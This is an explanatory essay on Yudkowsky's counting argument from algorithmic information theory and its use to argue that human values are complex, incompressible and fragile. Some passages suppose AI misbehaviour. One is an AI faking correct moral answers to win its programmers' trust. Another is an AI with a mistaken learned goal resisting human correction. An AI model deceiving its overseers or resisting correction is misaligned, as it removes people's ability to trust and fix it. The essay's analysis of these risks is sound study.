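# "Most complex things are not very compressible": Yudkowsky's counting argument and the complexity of human values

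## The 2016 page and the count behind it

*Most complex things are not very compressible* (2016) is a two-paragraph article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky argues that something that looks complicated very rarely has a very short description, because there are too few short descriptions to cover most such things. The reasoning comes from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The article does not mention human values, but a separate page on the same website, "Complexity of value", uses the same counting argument to support the claim that no simple goal would make an AI do what people want.

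The website was Arbital, which Yudkowsky pitched in 2014 and began building with a programmer in early 2015. It was meant to be a better Wikipedia, in which each page would explain one concept and the software would arrange pages in a sequence to suit the reader. In *Arbital postmortem*, the programmer recalls that around spring 2016 the team turned from AI safety towards intuitive explanations of mathematics. Yudkowsky's article, dated 27 June 2016, comes from that period. The project ended in 2017, and in February 2025 the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong moved Arbital's public pages to the forum. According to their announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words on the site. This article is among his shortest there, and it sits beneath a longer page, *Algorithmic complexity*, which gives the definitions.

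### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. It is also called algorithmic complexity. The handbook chapter *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990) adds the condition that the program starts with a blank memory, so that all the information about x has to be in the program. A string of a million 1s has low complexity, because a short program can print 1 a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains the whole record.

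Program length depends on the programming language, so the definition needs a fixed reference machine, which can be a language or a universal Turing machine. (A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite table of rules, and a universal one can run the program of any other.) Switching to a different reference machine changes K(x) by no more than a constant. If the shortest program for x in language A has 5,000 bits, a program in language B can consist of an interpreter for A followed by those 5,000 bits, and the interpreter has the same length whatever x is. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can matter a great deal for a single string. For example, a reference machine could be designed so that a one-bit program prints the whole of *Romeo and Juliet*, although only a few strings can have programs that short on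 any one machine.

Any compressor gives an upper bound on K(x), which is the length of the compressed file plus the length of the program that decompresses it. The true value may be far lower. The web essay *Complexity, Entropy and the Physics of gzip* describes a compiled program of 15,574 bytes that prints pseudo-random 0s and 1s from a fixed seed. Its only input is N, the number of characters to print, so the complexity of the output is at most 15,574 + (1/8) log N bytes. A compressor such as gzip works by finding repeated passages and uneven frequencies. Pseudo-random output has almost none of either, apart from using only two characters, so the compressed file keeps growing with N.

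Someone can show that a string is simple by producing a short program that prints it, but there is no general way to show that a string is complex. To be sure that no shorter program prints the string, one would have to run all the shorter programs. Some of them never stop, and no general procedure can identify which ones (this is the halting problem). Chaitin (1971), in *Computational Complexity and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, showed that proofs are limited too. He measured complexity in states, the rows of a Turing machine's rule table. For any consistent formal theory, one can build a machine that goes through the theory's proofs until it finds a proof that some string S needs more than n states, and then prints S. The machine needs about log2 n states to write down n, plus a fixed number for the search. For large n, that total is far less than n, so the machine would print a string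 that provably no machine of its size can print. Because this is a contradiction, the search must never succeed. Every such theory therefore has a limit beyond which it cannot prove any string complex, even though almost all strings are more complex than that. Smaller lower bounds can still have proofs. Yudkowsky accordingly writes that a tiny program for a Shakespeare play would be "extremely surprising", not that it is impossible.

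Visible intricacy is a poor guide to K(x). Arbital's standard example is the Mandelbrot set, whose border reveals more detail at every magnification. A very simple rule generates the whole set, so its complexity is very low. A picture of one small region deep inside the set can have higher complexity than the whole, because the program for it must also contain the region's exact location. Similarly, a program that prints every possible book in order is shorter than one that prints only *Romeo and Juliet*. Yudkowsky claims that things like the Mandelbrot set, which look complex but are not, are a tiny minority.

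### Counting the short programs

The argument for that claim is a count. A program is a string of bits. There is one program of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits, and so on up to 2^100 of 100 bits, which makes 2^101 − 1 in all. (Eric Rogstad, who worked on Arbital, asked in a comment whether the figure should be 2^100, but that would leave out every program shorter than 100 bits.) Each program prints at most one string before it stops. There are 2^1000 strings of 1000 bits, so fewer than one in 2^899 of them, a number with 271 digits, can have a program of 100 bits or less.

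Nothing depends on the particular numbers. There are fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs of at most n − k bits and exactly 2^n strings of n bits, and dividing one by the other gives the general bound, which Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, state as

P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(1−k)

for a string x drawn uniformly from all strings of n bits. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program ten bits shorter than itself, and for a saving of twenty bits the figure is about one in 500,000. The length of the string has dropped out, so a saving of twenty bits is as rare among strings of a million bits as among strings of a thousand. The bound also holds on every reference machine. Changing the machine changes which strings are the lucky ones, never how many there can be.

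The counting argument depends heavily on x being drawn uniformly, and Goldblum and colleagues themselves maintain that most real-world data are far more compressible than data drawn that way.

### *Romeo and Juliet*

Yudkowsky's main example is that it would be shocking if some Turing machine with 100 states (500 in the article's opening summary) printed the exact text of *Romeo and Juliet*. He supports this by counting 100-bit programs, but states and bits are different units. A machine with n states and two tape symbols has a rule table with 2n entries, one for each pair of state and scanned symbol. Each entry specifies one of four actions and one of n + 1 places to go next, counting "halt" as a place. That makes (4(n + 1))^(2n) possible machines, the two-symbol case of a formula in Chaitin's *On the Length of Programs for Computing Finite Binary Sequences*. This is about 2^1732 machines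 for 100 states and about 2^10,969 for 500.

Many of these machines are duplicates that differ only in how their states are numbered. Aaronson calculates in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* that, with the duplicates merged, an n-state machine takes n log2 n bits to specify, plus a term proportional to n. At 100 states, merging saves roughly 500 bits. A 100-state machine therefore holds between 1,200 and 1,700 bits of information, more than ten times what the article's count allows. The parent page's example is safer because its search covers "the first trillion Turing machines", and a trillion machines are too few to print every 40-bit string.

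Whether the conclusion survives the correction depends on how much information the play contains. Project Gutenberg's text runs to roughly 145,000 characters without the licence. English is very redundant, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated from experiments in which people guessed the next letter that each character carries only about one bit. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, got a similar figure by using a language model to calculate how improbable each token (a word or piece of a word) was in 925 Reddit stories. The average was 3.7 bits per token of three or four characters. At one bit per character, the play contains about 145,000 bits.

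That figure is rough, with errors in both directions. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that poems take noticeably more bits per character than web pages or Wikipedia articles, and most of the play is verse. They also found that for web text, the number of bits per character keeps falling as the model sees more of the preceding text, out to about 10,000 characters with no sign of a floor, whereas for poems it seems to level off.

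Yudkowsky's units were wrong by a factor of ten or more, but this doesn't change his conclusion. If the play carries 145,000 bits, there are about 2^145,000 texts of the same length that are equally plausible as English. Machines with 500 states can print at most 2^10,969 of them, fewer than one in 2^134,000. For there to be enough 500-state machines to print them all, English would have to carry less than 0.08 bits per character, about a thirteenth of Shannon's estimate. At Shannon's estimate, the machines would need more than 5,000 states.

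The count, though, is about the whole set of plausible texts. Applying it to this play assumes that the play is a typical member of the set and not one of the rare exceptions. That assumption fails for the digits of pi. The first 145,000 look just like rolls of a ten-sided die, and by the count almost no such sequence has a short program, but a short program prints these. People know that pi is an exception because they know where its digits come from. Nobody knows of anything comparable behind *Romeo and Juliet*, and it would be very odd if there were, but that judgement rests on what people know about plays and playwrights, not on the count.

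### The file that 7zip cannot shrink to a byte

A second example in the article is a 10-kilobyte text file that the compression program 7zip reduces to 2 kilobytes. Yudkowsky writes that trying other compression programs will never get the file down to one byte. A byte has 256 possible values, so any given compressor can reduce at most 256 files to a single byte, and this file is almost certainly not among them.

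Kaya Fallenstein objected in the comments that this is too strong as written. The limit of 256 holds for a compressor chosen before anyone has seen the file. Someone who already has the file, and can choose freely among "other compression programs", can keep composing compressions until the result is a byte. Fallenstein granted that this would be silly, since it produces a huge compressor specialised for one file, but it is not impossible.

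The reply is to count the choice of compressor as part of the file's description. To recover the file, one needs both the byte and the knowledge of which decompressor to run on it. If there are 2^m compressors to choose from, their one-byte outputs can together stand for at most 2^(m+8) files, and specifying the compressor takes m bits. Every bit saved by choosing a compressor to suit the file is needed to describe that choice. Kolmogorov complexity already includes this information, because one fixes the reference machine beforehand and everything else has to go into the program. Fallenstein's compressor resembles the perverse machine that prints Shakespeare from a single bit, and the same remedy applies to both.

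### Ten thousand propositions

In his second paragraph, Yudkowsky turns from strings to beliefs. Under Occam's razor, complicated hypotheses should get a low probability. He imagines someone who accepts this but asks how anyone can be sure that an apparently complex proposition doesn't come from a very simple mechanism. If that worry justified raising the proposition's probability, Occam's razor would no longer be useful.

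Yudkowsky again answers with arithmetic. If exactly one of 10,000 propositions is true, their probabilities must add up to 1, so they average 0.01%. Someone might raise proposition 1 to 5% on the grounds that it might have a high probability for reasons not yet discovered. But the same reasoning applies to every other proposition, and raising them all to 5% would make the probabilities add up to 500. At most twenty of the propositions can have a probability of 5% at once.

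This defeats any argument that could be made equally well for every proposition on the list, including a general appeal to hidden simplicity. But if somebody describes a specific mechanism that would make proposition 4,317 true, and the mechanism passes tests it could have failed, then the probability of proposition 4,317 should rise and the others should fall. If a proposition has a probability of 0.01% today, the chance that good arguments will later raise it to 5% or more is at most one in 500. If that chance were higher, the average of the proposition's possible future probabilities would exceed 0.01%, so its probability should already be higher.

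This argument requires the propositions to exclude one another, since 10,000 compatible propositions can all be likely together. The arithmetic also fixes only their average probability. Deciding which propositions deserve more than 0.01% and which deserve less requires a prior, a rule for assigning probabilities before seeing the evidence.

### From counting strings to the universal prior

Yudkowsky has in mind the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s as part of a general theory of prediction. It gives every program of length L the weight 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight of a string x is the total weight of all the programs that print it, which is roughly 2^−K(x). To keep the weights from adding up to more than 1, the theory includes only programs that mark their own end, so no program is the beginning of another. Under this prior, Yudkowsky writes,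 the fact that most complex-looking things cannot be compressed to a tiny program is "the same observation" as the fact that most propositions penalised by Occam's razor are no simpler than they look.

He does not derive this. A short calculation, found in neither the article nor its comments, suggests that the two observations are different.

One way to print a 1000-bit string is with a program that contains it literally, using *a* bits of code for "print what follows" and then the 1000 bits. Each such program has weight 2^−(*a*+1000), and there are 2^1000 of them, so their total weight is 2^−*a*. Another way is with a pseudo-random generator, which uses *b* bits of code to stretch a 100-bit seed into 1000 bits of output. Each of these programs has weight 2^−(*b*+100), and there are 2^100 seeds, so their total weight is 2^−*b*.

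The ratio of the two totals is 2^(b−a), which does not depend on the 900 bits that the generator saves. Each generated string has 2^900 times more weight because its program is shorter, but there are 2^900 times fewer such strings, so the two factors cancel. Looking at a string does not help to tell which kind it is either, since the output of a good generator looks as random as the literal strings.

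Under Solomonoff's universal prior, the odds that a complex-looking string of 1000 bits is as complex as it looks, and did not come from this generator, are 2^(b−a) to 1. A generator takes more code than an instruction to copy, so b is normally larger than a and the odds still favour real complexity. They are about a billion to one if the generator needs thirty more bits, and about a thousand to one if it needs ten more. Other generators would each lower the odds slightly. These odds are far below the 2^899 to 1 that the count gives for a uniform draw, so that figure does not carry over to this prior. The argument about the 10,000 propositions still holds, because probabilities must add up to 1 under any prior.

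Yudkowsky allowed for such cases by beginning his claim about complex-looking data with an exception, "Unless something was specifically generated by a simple algorithm". The exception is negligible for strings drawn uniformly. Under the universal prior, it covers a share of the probability that depends on how much code the algorithm takes, and the conclusion about any particular thing then depends almost entirely on whether the exception applies to it. That is a question about how the thing came to be, and the article contains no method for answering it.

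## How the count was applied to human values, 2007 to 2017

Yudkowsky wrote about the complexity of human values long before he wrote about *Romeo and Juliet* and 7zip. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner is in a wheelchair, and the owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump can't take instructions in English, so the owner gives it a photograph of her and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air, away from the centre.

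The owner could add a rule against explosions, but then she might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each patch leaves other routes open, and the list of things that matter keeps growing. The owner wants her to be unburned and untraumatised as well as alive, and would give up the family dog to save her, but not another person. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He measures the size of that morality by its Kolmogorov complexity. A brain is finite, so some finite program would reproduce every judgment a person would make, but that doesn't make the program small. (In a preface added in 2024, he insists that this was the essay's point, and not any limit on what an AI could understand.)

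The essay contains no count and no lower bound. Yudkowsky compares the endless patches to programming a calculator by typing in sums one at a time, such as "fifteen plus fifteen equals thirty". The comparison fits his conclusion poorly, because arithmetic has a very short program. An endless list of patches may mean that no simple rule exists, or only that nobody has found one yet.

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) adds that losing one part of human value could make the whole future worthless. Without boredom, a mind might replay a single best experience forever, and without consciousness, nobody would be there to enjoy anything. He claims this of more than one part of human value, but not of every part.

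### The three propositions

The counting argument appears in Arbital's *Complexity of value*, which Yudkowsky last edited in April 2016, two months before the article on compression. He starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If that is right, a very capable AI will not be good automatically, but making it good might still be easy. If a good goal took barely more code than the goal of making diamonds, programmers could simply write it in. Complexity of value is the further claim that they can't, because a goal that would lead to good outcomes takes a large amount of information to write out directly.

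To make this plausible, Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky thinks most attempts to treat one item on the list as only a means to another fail, because a powerful AI could get the second without the first. For example, people with more freedom are often happier, but an AI that maximised happiness could get more of it from a vast number of brains set permanently to bliss.

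The whole list is under eighty words long, so the complexity of value must lie in the definitions of the items rather than in their number. A definition would have to separate a valuable friendship from a worthless imitation, for example. Yudkowsky doubts that many of these definitions are short, and writes that the list would not fit on a page of Python code. He also grants that settling the matter requires first settling what makes a moral claim correct.

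He then divides the thesis into three propositions, which he calls intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility. He takes these, together with orthogonality, to imply that no simple hand-coded goal would achieve even 20% of the possible value.

Intrinsic complexity means that value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a person trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs receiving high rewards. After correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a convincing simulation. The person explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. At every stage it needs a fact it could not have worked out from the earlier answers. Yudkowsky calls this "a very bad example" that may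 still convey the right intuition. He thinks writing the full definition by hand would be at least as hard as hand-writing a rule that recognises pictures of cats, which he regards as impossible.

Yudkowsky uses the count to argue that human value is incompressible, meaning that attempts to reduce it to an elegant principle will fail. Most strings of 1000 bytes have no short description, he reasons, so we should expect human value not to have one either. He gives two examples of failed reductions. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce it to better compression of sensory input.

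The Arbital page says that fewer than 1 in 1024 of all 1000-byte strings can be compressed to 990 bytes. This is true, but it greatly understates Yudkowsky's case. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so the bound is about 1 in 2^79, or one string in 600 billion trillion. Yudkowsky confused bits with bytes, and 1 in 1024, or 1 in 2^10, is the figure for saving ten *bits*.

Even so, he offers the count only as a reason to expect simple proposals to fail. There are too many proposals to refute together, and he says there is "no central demonstration" that they are all wrong. As with the 10,000 propositions, specific evidence for one simple principle could still outweigh the count. He also treats a description of human value as if it were a typical 1000-byte string, and he does not defend that assumption on the page.

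The count applies less directly to the second half of Yudkowsky's incompressibility claim, that no simple instruction will *happen* to produce outcomes of high value. An instruction can lead to an outcome that someone would rank highly without reproducing that person's values. Wei Dai's *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010) had already separated the complexity of values from the complexity of outcomes, while accepting that values are complex. A complicated set of preferences could rank a very simple outcome highest. How likely a simple instruction is to work by luck depends on how many outcomes are good enough, which can't be learned from a count of short programs.

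### Why fragility needs its own argument

Suppose an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1000 bytes, and an AI receives only 950 of them. According to the fragility proposition on the Arbital page, the result may have 0% of the value rather than 95%, for instance because the missing bytes contained the requirement that somebody be conscious to experience the happiness.

This does not follow from the count. For example, value might consist of 500 separate goods, each with a score from 0 to 1 and a 16-bit weight. The weights take up 1000 bytes, and if they are random, almost certainly no program can shorten them much. Losing 50 bytes means losing 25 of the weights, so the AI ignores 25 of the goods. If total value is the weighted sum of the scores, the AI loses at most what those 25 goods would have contributed to the best possible outcome, which is about 5% if they are typical.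 It still achieves roughly 95% of the value, however powerful it is.

If total value is instead the product of the scores, with the weights as exponents, an AI that ignores just one good may let that good's score fall to zero, which makes the total zero. Both versions contain the same 1000 bytes of weights, and specifying whether to add or multiply takes only a few more bits. They are equally complex and incompressible, but only the product is fragile.

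Something can also be fragile without being complex. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares losing part of human value to dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. The analogy illustrates fragility well, but a ten-digit phone number contains only about 33 bits of information.

Fragility therefore depends on how the parts of human value combine. Consciousness looks like a factor in a product, since many people would see no worth in a future that nobody experiences. Other cases are less clear. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that some of his friends endorse futures that Yudkowsky regards as worthless, such as endless repetition of the best experience or a life of bliss inside a simulation. He also cites Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk,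 who objects that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of small difference. Removing consciousness altogether may be a small change to the text of a specification, but it is a large change to the values.

The closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has found is "extremal Goodhart", a version of the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. An AI's goal might be slightly wrong but agree well with the true one over a limited range of familiar options. A very powerful AI would search a much larger range, where the agreement may break down. If it does, you can't infer anything about an outcome's true value from the fact that it scores as high as possible on the wrong goal. You should then expect the outcome to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter and energy, which would be worth almost nothing.

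Carlsmith does not think this argument is conclusive, because it requires an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down. In the weighted-sum example, the wrong goal stays close to the true one across every possible outcome, so searching harder can't make them diverge. With the product, the wrong goal can be at its highest while the true value is zero.

Carlsmith also notes that the argument applies to people as well as AIs. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness might, with enough power, each fill the universe with things the other considers worthless. If small differences in values are always fatal, most people are "paperclippers" relative to one another. Carlsmith thinks that plenty of humans would create a future much better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values can survive a great deal of optimisation, and what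 matters is which errors an AI is likely to have. The count can't show this, because it treats all missing bits alike.

Fragility by itself would not make a good future unlikely either. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, accepts that only a narrow range of futures may capture most of the achievable value. But very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, so one is unlikely to arise by accident, and aeroplanes are still common because engineers aim for them. The difficulty of hitting a small target on purpose depends on the method.

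### Truth-finding has a simple core

Yudkowsky contrasts morality with truth-finding. He thinks the ideal way to form beliefs comes down to something like two rules: preferring simpler hypotheses and preferring hypotheses that match the evidence. Natural selection shaped human minds to find fruit, avoid poisonous snakes and work out who was plotting against them. This gave them enough of those two rules that people later discovered general relativity, which no hunter-gatherer had needed. He expects an AI trained on many different factual problems to generalise in a similar way.

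In his view, normativity, his word for what makes actions and outcomes right or good, has no such core. It has many independent parts, so an AI that learns to act well on problems A, B and C may act badly on a very different problem D. Complexity might have this effect because it raises the number of judgments a learner needs. A yes-or-no judgment carries at most one bit, so a learner that treats every 1000-byte specification as equally likely needs at least 8,000 judgments to find the right one, whereas a 20-byte principle might take as few as 160. If the training cases never involve some of the 8,000 bits, the learner can only guess them.

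That calculation assumes a learner with no relevant knowledge. A learner that already knows a lot about people could start with far better guesses, and the size of the full specification would then be a poor guide to how many examples it needs.

Carlsmith quotes a later argument by Yudkowsky that supports the contrast without using the count. When an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail and reality "hits back". But an AI whose goal fits the training cases and diverges elsewhere can act on that goal without any of its predictions failing. This is a good reason to expect that learning about the world will not correct an AI's goals. The argument would apply equally if the right goal were very simple, so it does not show that morality has no simple core.

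Yudkowsky also warns that if an AI gives correct moral answers on problems unlike its training cases, it may have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. The more confident someone is that value is complex, he writes, the more they should suspect the AI of doing so. This makes the prediction difficult to test, because bad answers on new problems would support the thesis, but good answers would make a confident believer suspect deception. To count good answers as evidence against the thesis, one would need a separate way to check why the AI gave them.

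### Goals that an AI learns from people

Yudkowsky's thesis applies only to an AI whose goal is complete when the programmers finish writing it, and which learns nothing more from people. He says that there is no simple "non-meta" solution, and when a reader asked what that meant, he gave examples of the meta solutions he was excluding. One is an AI that learns values from labelled examples and asks about ambiguous cases. Another models what people mean by their instructions and does that. A third is coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. He also requires a method that is feasible and acceptable, which rules out, for instance, a short program that finds human values by re-running evolution.

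His cat example fits this exclusion. Programmers couldn't write a rule for recognising cats, but by 2016 they had trained neural networks to do it from labelled photographs. The learning program can be short because most of the information comes from the photographs. Likewise, a short rule for learning values could get its information from people. In the theory's terms, K(values) would be high, but the conditional complexity K(values|people) could be low. The conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs the values when given data about people, and the data itself isn't counted in that length.

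Arbital listed writing such a rule as an unsolved problem, and as of 2017 no formal proposal had survived criticism. Training data might leave 50 of the 1000 bytes ambiguous, which would be disastrous if value is fragile. An error in the learning rule could be just as serious. An AI that is unsure of its goal has a reason to let people correct it, since they may know something it doesn't. Once it has learned everything its rule allows, that reason disappears, and it will pursue whatever goal the rule has produced. If the rule was wrong, the AI may resist correction as firmly as if programmers had written in the wrong goal directly.

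A commenter on the page doubted that the degree of complexity makes any difference in practice. The commenter thought it obvious that people's wants are not so simple and certain that they would commit irrevocably to a written specification. Even if everyone were certain that they wanted only as much diamond as possible, the commenter argued, nobody should be ready to fix that goal permanently, so an AI would need to remain open to correction whether human values took a hundred bytes or a million to specify.

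The reply was that complexity also matters for much more modest systems. If people were unsure only about humanity's long-term future, and there were a simple, reliable way to tell good outcomes from catastrophic ones in everyday tasks, they could build an AI that carried out limited instructions without first solving the rest of the problem. But if it takes a great deal of information even to get every car painted pink without the AI filling galaxies with pink cars, a limited AI is dangerous too.

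This is a good answer to the commenter, but it concerns a different complexity. A description of what separates a finished paint job from a catastrophe could be much shorter than a description of everything people value, and Frankena's list doesn't help estimate the length of the first description.

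## Does the count hold for things that have a history?

The count applies to a particular string only if every string was equally likely to be produced. Human values were instead produced by natural selection, culture and individual lives, and a process can strongly favour compressible results. The physicist Ard Louis suggests in *Why the world is simple* that many natural processes do. He relies on the coding theorem, which links how often a process produces something to how short its description is. He argues that, when applied to evolution, the theorem implies an exponential bias towards more symmetrical outcomes.

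### How compressible real data are

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the data people use in machine learning could be drawn uniformly at random. They used bzip2 to compress a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, including the decompressor. They calculate that a uniformly drawn file would have a probability below 1 in 10^1,292,913,987 of compressing that far. When they shuffled the review data, it compressed to 836.7 megabytes. Shuffling made proportionally less difference to LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, which compressed to 8.36 gigabytes in its original order and 9.69 gigabytes shuffled.

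They also compressed labels, which are closer to values, since a moral judgment is something like a label that a person attaches to a situation. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10, contains small photographs in ten categories. Each label takes log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the labels for its 50,000 training images take about 21 kilobytes. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the labels take about 42 kilobytes.

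A trained network can shorten this. For each photograph it assigns a probability to every label, and a standard coding method then stores the correct label in about −log2 p bits, where p is the probability that the network gave it. A label with a probability of 90% costs 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 1% costs 6.6. Anyone decoding the labels needs the network as well, so its description counts towards the total:

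K(labels|images) ≤ Σ −log2 p(label|image) + K(network) + a small overhead

Goldblum and colleagues kept the network's description short by adjusting only a few thousand numbers in training and then rounding them. The code took about 2.5 kilobytes. The totals for the image datasets were small enough to rule out uniformly drawn labels with extremely high confidence. They also tried tables on subjects such as flight delays and advertisement clicks, and the method worked on most of them.

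Memorising the labels would not have achieved this. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits could fit random labels but could not compress them, because describing such a network takes at least as many bits as it saves on the labels. Goldblum and colleagues prove that if labels are uniformly random and the dataset is large enough, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing. People predict one another's moral judgments about new cases much better than chance, so those judgments can't be a typical string either.

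Researchers tend to pick datasets from which something can be learned, and Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for all data. Still, given these findings, a uniform random draw is a poor model of anything with a history.

This weakens Yudkowsky's thesis less than it may seem to. The compressed Amazon reviews still take up more than three billion bits, far more than one line of code. A set of judgments can also be far more compressible than the rule behind it. Suppose a 1000-byte specification settles a million yes-or-no moral questions. The answers take up a million bits, but the specification and a short program for applying it can reproduce them all and take up little more than 8,000 bits. The answers shrink by 99%, even if the specification itself can't be compressed at all.

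### The genome as a ceiling

The human genome puts a rough limit on how much information innate values can contain. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries at most two bits, which limits the total to about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

The true figure for innate values must be far lower, because the same genome also encodes livers, bones and an immune system, and long stretches of it are repetitive. The limit also doesn't count the machinery of the cell, which a genome needs in much the same way that a program needs a reference machine.

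The 775-megabyte ceiling set by DNA does not apply to everything an adult values, because culture and experience can add information. For example, what counts as a good reputation or a fair share depends partly on language, upbringing and events, none of which is in anyone's DNA.

The 775-megabyte ceiling is compatible with Yudkowsky's thesis, since it is 775,000 times the length of his 1000-byte example. Innate values could take up a thousandth of the genome and still be much too long for a page of Python. The ceiling also allows that they could be reduced to a 20-byte principle. It only excludes the view that innate values need more than the whole genome could hold.

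### A short program that re-runs evolution

In a caveat on Arbital, Yudkowsky considers a Turing machine of perhaps 100 states that picks out value by simulating whole evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species to find one that resembles humanity. A 100-state machine can be described in at most about 1,700 bits, or a little over 200 bytes. If such a machine exists, the Kolmogorov complexity of value is no higher than that, and a 1000-byte specification of value is one of the rare strings that compress well.

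Whether human values have a short description depends on how much of human value was an accident. A program that runs through every possible history still needs an address to pick out the right result. If one species in a hundred billion has values close enough to ours, 37 bits are enough. But if our values depend on 8,000 independent accidents, each of which could equally well have gone the other way, the address takes about 8,000 bits and the program saves nothing. Natural selection follows a simple rule, favouring whatever leaves more surviving descendants, but that rule can't replace the address because people want many things that do nothing for their descendants.

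Nobody knows how long the address would be. Yudkowsky excludes the machine for other reasons. Running it would take an unrealistic amount of computing power and would mean mistreating simulated minds on an enormous scale. His thesis must therefore be about specifications that people could find and use in practice, not about plain Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores how long a program takes to run.

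Considering only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps doesn't fully solve the problem. The counting argument still holds, because a time limit can only shorten the list of programs. But the output of a fast pseudo-random generator has low complexity even under the time limit, and someone who has only the output has no practical way to discover that.

### Structure and randomness for a limited observer

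Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that depends on what an observer with limited computing power could learn. They consider every program P that can, within T steps, generate samples of some data X and calculate the probability of any given sample. As with the image labels, each program yields a description in two parts, the program itself and the data encoded using its probabilities. If P* is the program with the shortest total description on average, then

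S_T(X) = length of P*

H_T(X) = average of log2 1/P*(X)

They call S_T the epiplexity of the data. It measures the structure worth putting into a program. H_T, the time-bounded entropy, measures what remains unpredictable even with the best program.

A thousand coin tosses have about 1000 bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives every sequence the same probability. An alternating string of 0s and 1s has very little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if secure pseudo-random generators exist, their output also has almost maximal entropy and almost no structure for an observer with a realistic time limit. Like the coin tosses, the incompressible strings that dominate the count contain a lot of information but no structure to learn.

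In Conway's Game of Life, a short rule for switching the cells of a grid on and off can produce a lot of structure. An observer with unlimited time could just run the rule, but one with less time does better by learning which patterns emerge, such as small groups of cells that travel across the grid, and how they interact. Describing these patterns can take more information than the rule contains. Human values could be similar. Even if a short program could produce them by re-running evolution, anyone who can't run that program may need a much longer description.

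That is a more defensible version of Yudkowsky's thesis, but the work on epiplexity does not show that it is true. Epiplexity is measured for a source of data, so someone would first have to choose one, such as a large record of moral judgments. The best program for predicting those judgments would contain a great deal about language and everyday life, and we could not tell from its length how much of it concerned values. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is relevant to any particular task.

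### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

Even an observer who could predict everything a person would do might not know what the person wanted. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem.

They divide behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in each situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. A pair (p, R) fits the observed behaviour if p(R) = π. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is.

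Three degenerate pairs fit any behaviour:

- **Indifferent:** the person wants nothing, so R is 0 everywhere, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
- **Greedy:** R is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- **Anti-greedy:** R is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

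Every pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function that fits the behaviour also has a reversed version, (−p, −R). Given any reward function, −p produces the behaviour that p would produce given its negative, so the two minus signs cancel and the behaviour stays the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with Alice, a poker player who can call or fold. To extend their example, suppose she calls with a strong hand, and also calls with a weak one after a heavy loss. A sensible explanation is that she wants money but plays badly when upset. All five explanations in the table predict exactly what she does.

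| Explanation | Strong hand: reward for call / fold | Weak hand after a loss: reward for call / fold | How Alice chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Calls whatever the reward |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| Sensible | 0.5 / 0 | −0.5 / 0 | Takes the higher reward, but always calls after a heavy loss |
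| Sensible, reversed | −0.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | Takes the lower reward, but always calls after a heavy loss |

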